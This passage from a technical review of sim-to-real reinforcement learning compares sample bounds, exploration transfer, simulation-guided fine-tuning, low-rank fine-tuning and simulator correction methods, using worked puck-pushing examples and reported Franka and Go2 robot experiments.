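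The cost rises quickly when there are several candidate policies. Each of K candidates needs its own episodes, and all K averages have to be accurate at once, which replaces log(2/δ) with log(2K/δ). The averages also have to be within ε/2, because the learner may overestimate the policy it picks and underestimate the best one. The total is then

K · 2H²/ε² · log(2K/δ) episodes.

| Candidates | Episodes for each | Total |
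|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| 15 | 5,100 | 77,000 |
| 100 | 6,600 | 660,000 |

Narrowing the list of candidate policies in simulation first therefore saves real trials. The exploration-transfer algorithm compares only two policies at the end, and even that comparison uses half of its real trials.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible rewards, but a policy that almost always succeeds can be verified with far fewer trials. If a policy's true success rate were below 95%, the probability of 59 successes in a row would be below 5%. So 59 successes without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%. Since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, this one is also within 0.05 of optimal. The real trials therefore give a PAC guarantee without requiring a bound on the simulator's error. If a policy succeeds only 60% of the time, however, more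 trials of that policy cannot show whether a better one exists.

Bad policies are even easier to detect. A policy with a 95% success rate would fail five trials in a row with probability of about three in ten million. The first few real trials should therefore be used to test the simulator's best policy.

### Exploration on robots

For their robot tests, Wagenmaker and colleagues replaced the exploration policies of their theorem with a group of neural-network policies. A separate network, the discriminator, predicts from a state which policy in the group reached it. In simulation, the policies earn the task reward plus a bonus when the discriminator is correct, so they learn to behave differently from one another without straying far from the task. In the real environment, they collect data for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can learn from data collected by any policy.

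One test used a simulator of the Tycho arm, which has to touch a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick. A second version of the simulator, with twice the control frequency and different action limits, stood in for the real robot and gave a reward only on contact. The policy trained to solve the task never touched the ball in this second version, so its data contained no rewards for SAC to learn from. The exploration policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for SAC to learn the task. Training from scratch was much slower and ended with a much lower reward.

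On the same task, policies trained only to differ from one another did considerably worse than policies that also pursued the task. The theorem requires policies that cover everything in the simulator, but here the useful exploration was close to the task.

These results average eight runs, two "real" runs for each of four rounds of simulator training. The listed settings give 70 million training steps in the "real" environment, or about 1.6 million episodes, if that entry is correct. The results don't show that a few hundred episodes are enough.

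In another simulated test, a Franka arm had to hammer a nail whose position and stiffness were well outside the range it had trained on. Both methods used SAC to fine-tune the policy that was best in the simulator. The arm improved slowly with data from that policy alone, but it learned faster and reached a much higher success rate with data from ten exploration policies.

In the real-world test, a Franka arm had to push a 75 mm wide puck from the middle of a surface to its edge. The policy's only inputs were the positions of the gripper and the puck, given as four numbers, and its output set how far the gripper moved, eight times a second. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies in simulation, with random table friction and noisy observations, for 20 million steps, which took about three hours. They then fine-tuned on the real arm for about 90 minutes. Exploration transfer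 solved the task in all six runs. Fine-tuning the simulator's best policy on data that policy collected failed in all six, and training from scratch did worse than either.

Six runs per method are few, but enough to show a difference. If the choice of method had no effect, there would be a 1 in 924 chance that all six successes came from exploration transfer. The success rate is much less certain, since a method that works 61% of the time would still succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time. The six runs also seem to share one set of exploration policies. If so, they don't show how often training in the simulator produces a useful set.

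### Fine-tuning towards states the simulator values

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the simulator only to provide a starting policy, which often gets worse before it improves. The method of Yin and colleagues, simulation-guided fine-tuning, also keeps the simulator's value function V_sim and uses it to change the reward:

r̄(s, s′) = r(s) + γ · V_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

Over k steps the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the k-step objective of the previous section minus a constant.

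The theory rests on a condition that Yin and colleagues call improvability. In every state, some real action must satisfy

r(s) + γ · (average of V_sim(s′)) ≥ V_sim(s).

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that a robot that always takes such an action collects at least V_sim(s) in real reward. So if V_sim is within v of the real optimal value everywhere, the robot loses at most v. Choosing the best k real steps before relying on V_sim reduces this bound to about γᵏv. An earlier bound that does not assume the condition is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γᵏ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and k = 1.

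Improvability rules out simulators that overestimate the achievable value. In the puck simulator where a shove from Start succeeds with probability 0.95, V_sim at Start is 0.95, and no real push has a value that high. Jiang's repair algorithm instead needs a simulator whose optimal value is at least the real optimum. The choice of method therefore depends partly on whether the simulator's values are too high or too low.

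The simulator that gives the tap from Short a success probability of 0.4 instead of the true 0.9 does satisfy the condition. With k = 1, the robot still shoves first, because V_sim is too low at Short, and it succeeds half the time. With k = 2, it learns from the real outcomes of both pushes and can find the best policy, which succeeds with probability 0.82.

Yin and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable for robots, using the example of a pendulum with unmodelled friction. The real pendulum can follow every simulated motion, however large the friction, if its motor is strong enough to cancel the friction by pushing harder.

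The method was tested on five real tasks with a Franka arm that received five commands a second. In the simulator, a rigid puck represented a towel and a soft ball.

| Task | Steps per episode | Success after fine-tuning | Time | Most episodes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering a nail | 50 | 100% | within 1 hour | 360 |
| Pushing a puck, a towel or a soft ball | 40 | 100% | within 1 hour | 450 |
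| Inserting a table leg | 40 | 70% | within 2 hours | 900 |

The last column assumes that the robot never pauses between episodes, so the true counts are lower. Each run of the SAC-based version began with 20 real episodes collected with the simulator's policy. Yin and colleagues report that their method needs up to ten times fewer real samples than other fine-tuning methods.

A version that changed the reward but kept the full horizon did worse, so the short horizon seems to matter too. Yin and colleagues used k = 1 in the SAC-based version of their method and k = 4 in a version that planned with a learned dynamics model. In separate tests between two simulators, the choice of k barely affected a walking task but greatly affected putting a peg into a hole, which requires more precise actions.

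The hours in the table exclude the time spent tuning each method for the real robot, which Yin and colleagues found was substantial. Every real episode used for tuning would count toward a PAC bound. The method also needs frequent, informative rewards. Yin and colleagues computed these from tracked object positions, but such rewards are hard to get from raw camera images.

### Changing less of the policy

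Another way to save real data is to restrict how the policy can change. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, do this for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They freeze each weight matrix W₀ of the trained policy and add a small correction:

output = W₀x + BAx

B has one column and A has one row, so their product has rank 1. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this leaves 1,024 numbers to learn instead of 262,144. "Low rank" here refers to the change to the network and is unrelated to low-rank MDPs. The value network gets the same correction. A separate recovery policy takes over when the robot is about to fall.

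In tests between two physics programs, this reduced fine-tuning time by 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping. Corrections of rank 2, 4 or 8 were slower and did no better even after 230 minutes. With full fine-tuning and the same safety system, the robot had an average of 17.5 failures while learning to jump, compared with 2 for the rank-1 version. (The text of the paper gives 27 for full fine-tuning, but its table gives 17.5.)

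On the real robot, 60 minutes of training with the method raised the average jumping reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning levelled off near −15. A plausible explanation is that noisy data are enough to estimate a correction in a few directions but not in hundreds of thousands. The method has no sample bound, and its reported 46.5% saving is the average of the two simulated results, not a measured saving of real trials.

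Daneshmand and colleagues also found that fine-tuning failed when they froze the value network from simulation. This is compatible with the method of Yin and colleagues, which freezes V_sim but uses it only to indicate which states the robot should aim for. In the version based on SAC, a new value network learns from the real data how well the current policy is doing.

### Correcting what matters in the simulator

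Engineers usually correct a simulator by adjusting parameters such as friction and mass until its predictions match real data. This can use up real trials on details that don't affect which policy is best. Suppose the puck simulator is right about everything except the success probability θ of a shove from Start. In the simulator, shoving first is worth θ and tapping first is worth 0.72 + 0.2θ, so tapping first is better whenever θ is below 0.9. The true value is 0.5, but any θ above 0 and below 0.9 leads to the best real policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten real shoves are enough to get an estimate below 0.9 with 95% probability, while estimating θ to within 0.05 with the same probability takes about 740.

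Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, fit the simulator's parameters θ according to how well the resulting policy performs in reality. An inner loop trains a policy in the simulator, and an outer loop changes θ to increase that policy's real reward.

The outer loop needs to know how the policy's parameters φ respond to a small change in θ. Let g(φ, θ) be the policy gradient in the simulator, which is zero once training has converged. It has to stay zero when θ changes, so

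dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ.

The engineer can use real episodes to estimate how the reward changes with φ, then use the chain rule to calculate how it changes with θ. If several values of θ are equally good, as in the puck example, the engineer can choose the one that predicts best. Anand and colleagues prove that the inner loop doesn't have to finish before each change to θ, as long as the policy adapts much faster than the simulator.

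The gradient only measures the effect of small changes to the simulator. If the puck simulator starts at θ = 0.95, shoving is still the best policy at a slightly lower θ, so the real reward doesn't change and the gradient is zero, even though θ should move towards 0.9. The method therefore needs policies that respond smoothly to the simulator, for example by choosing actions at random with probabilities that depend on their values. The guarantee is about convergence, and the tests are simple simulated examples, so neither indicates how many trials a real robot would need.

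*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* instead looks for a simulator that no policy can exploit. Its objective is

min over simulators of max over policies π of |V_real(π) − V_sim(π)|.

If this maximum is x, direct transfer loses at most 2x. For rewards up to 1, the value error of every policy is at most γκ/(1−γ) times the simulator's average total-variation error on the real data. The coverage constant κ is the largest ratio between a policy's expected discounted visits to a state-action pair and that pair's share of the data. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so κ is at least 1/(1−γ).

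For γ = 0.9, κ is at least 10 and the factor in the bound is at least 90. To keep every value error below 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, the average total-variation error must be about 0.001. If the estimation error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples, this takes about 800,000 real transitions, not counting a factor for the size of the simulator class. κ may be much larger than 10, and computing it requires knowing where the exploiting policies go.

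To find such policies, the learner trains a policy in the real environment with the simulator's one-step error as its reward. The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem only gives an upper bound on the error in a policy's value. If no policy can collect much one-step error, every policy's simulated value is close to its real value. Simulated values can be accurate even when one-step errors are large, because errors along a path may cancel.

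In simulated tests on five control problems, the method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 in regions with abrupt dynamics, such as contact with the ground. The baseline trained only on the initial data, so the improvement could come from the new objective, better-chosen samples, or both. In a second experiment, both methods got a million steps in the "real" environment, which would take a robot about 56 hours at five commands a second. New policies were then trained entirely in the learned simulators. The new method's policies came close to optimal on all four tasks, while the baseline's policies failed on three.

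Another option is to leave the simulator uncorrected but restart it from states in a batch of real data, as Chen, Xie and colleagues do in *State Revisit and Re-explore*. The simulator's errors then have fewer steps in which to build up. The paper's physical test, with a robot balancing on two wheels, also used a million real steps.

### Simulators of graded accuracy and cost

Engineers often have a simulator that falls between a crude one and the real robot, such as a slower physics program with better contact forces. Cutler, Walsh and How (2015) arrange such environments in a chain from the crudest simulator, where the learner starts, to the real robot. When the learner moves up a level, it uses the Q-values it has learned, plus a margin for error, as upper limits on the values there, so it tries only actions that could still be best. If it finds different dynamics at the new level, it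 can take that information back down and plan again where samples are quicker to collect.

The margin must be large enough that the upper limits hold. If the gate is closed in the simulator, the only valid margin is one so large that it excludes nothing. With a valid margin, the upper levels mostly have to test the mistakes of the levels below. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that their two-environment problem is a special case of such a multi-fidelity MDP.

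An intermediate simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed to compare policies. Suppose H = 10 and every policy's simulated value is known to be within 0.5 of its real value. Any policy whose simulated value is more than 1 below the best simulated value can't be the best in reality. If this reduces a list of 100 policies to two, the comparison takes 7,000 real episodes instead of 660,000. By the simulation lemma, ε_sim ≤ 0.005 would be enough to guarantee the 0.5 limit, but establishing that from real data could take more trials than the shorter list saves.

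### Measured budgets and required budgets

The 90 minutes of real puck pushing allowed at most 960 episodes, at eight commands a second and 45 steps per episode. The exploration transfer theorem's bound, d²H¹⁶/ε⁸, is about 10²² episodes for H = 45, with only four features and a tolerated loss of 10% of the maximum reward. Even the tabular bound, SAH³/ε², is about 400 million episodes with ten cells for each of the four coordinates and nine possible pushes. The robot succeeded with so few episodes because its problem is much easier than the worst case. Nearby positions behave alike, the reward gives feedback at every step, and the exploration policies already move towards the puck.

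The experiments also do not provide a PAC guarantee. Measuring one final policy's success rate to within five percentage points takes about 740 episodes, or 70 minutes without pauses, which is nearly as long as the fine-tuning.

None of the robot experiments measured ε_sim. It can be as high as 1 for a slightly wrong physics engine, which is far more than the theorem allows. The theorem also assumes finitely many actions, but the arm's movements were continuous. Nor did anyone check that the real dynamics have low rank, that the network can represent every function the regression needs, or that V_sim is improvable in every state. The successes therefore support the idea of transferring exploration or values, but they don't test the theorems.

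All these methods assume that simulated and real observations mean the same thing. The robot experiments approximately met this assumption by tracking positions. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the sim-to-real gap to language-model agents, where a change as ordinary as the user's language can break the assumption. In one set of tests they cite, GPT-5's error rate when calling software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions were in Chinese instead of English.

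No theorem here gives the best way to divide a few hundred episodes, but the robot results suggest testing the simulator's best policy first and stopping as soon as it is clearly failing. If the policy gets close to the goal, fine-tuning guided by V_sim seems the best use of the remaining trials. If it never earns any reward, as on the Tycho task, fine-tuning has no reward to learn from, and exploration policies should come first. Correcting the simulator makes most sense when the engineer suspects one or two parameters or plans to use the same simulator for many tasks. Both exploration transfer and simulation-guided fine-tuning solved a puck-pushing task on a real Franka arm, but neither paper compares the two methods, so choosing between them is still a matter of judgement.
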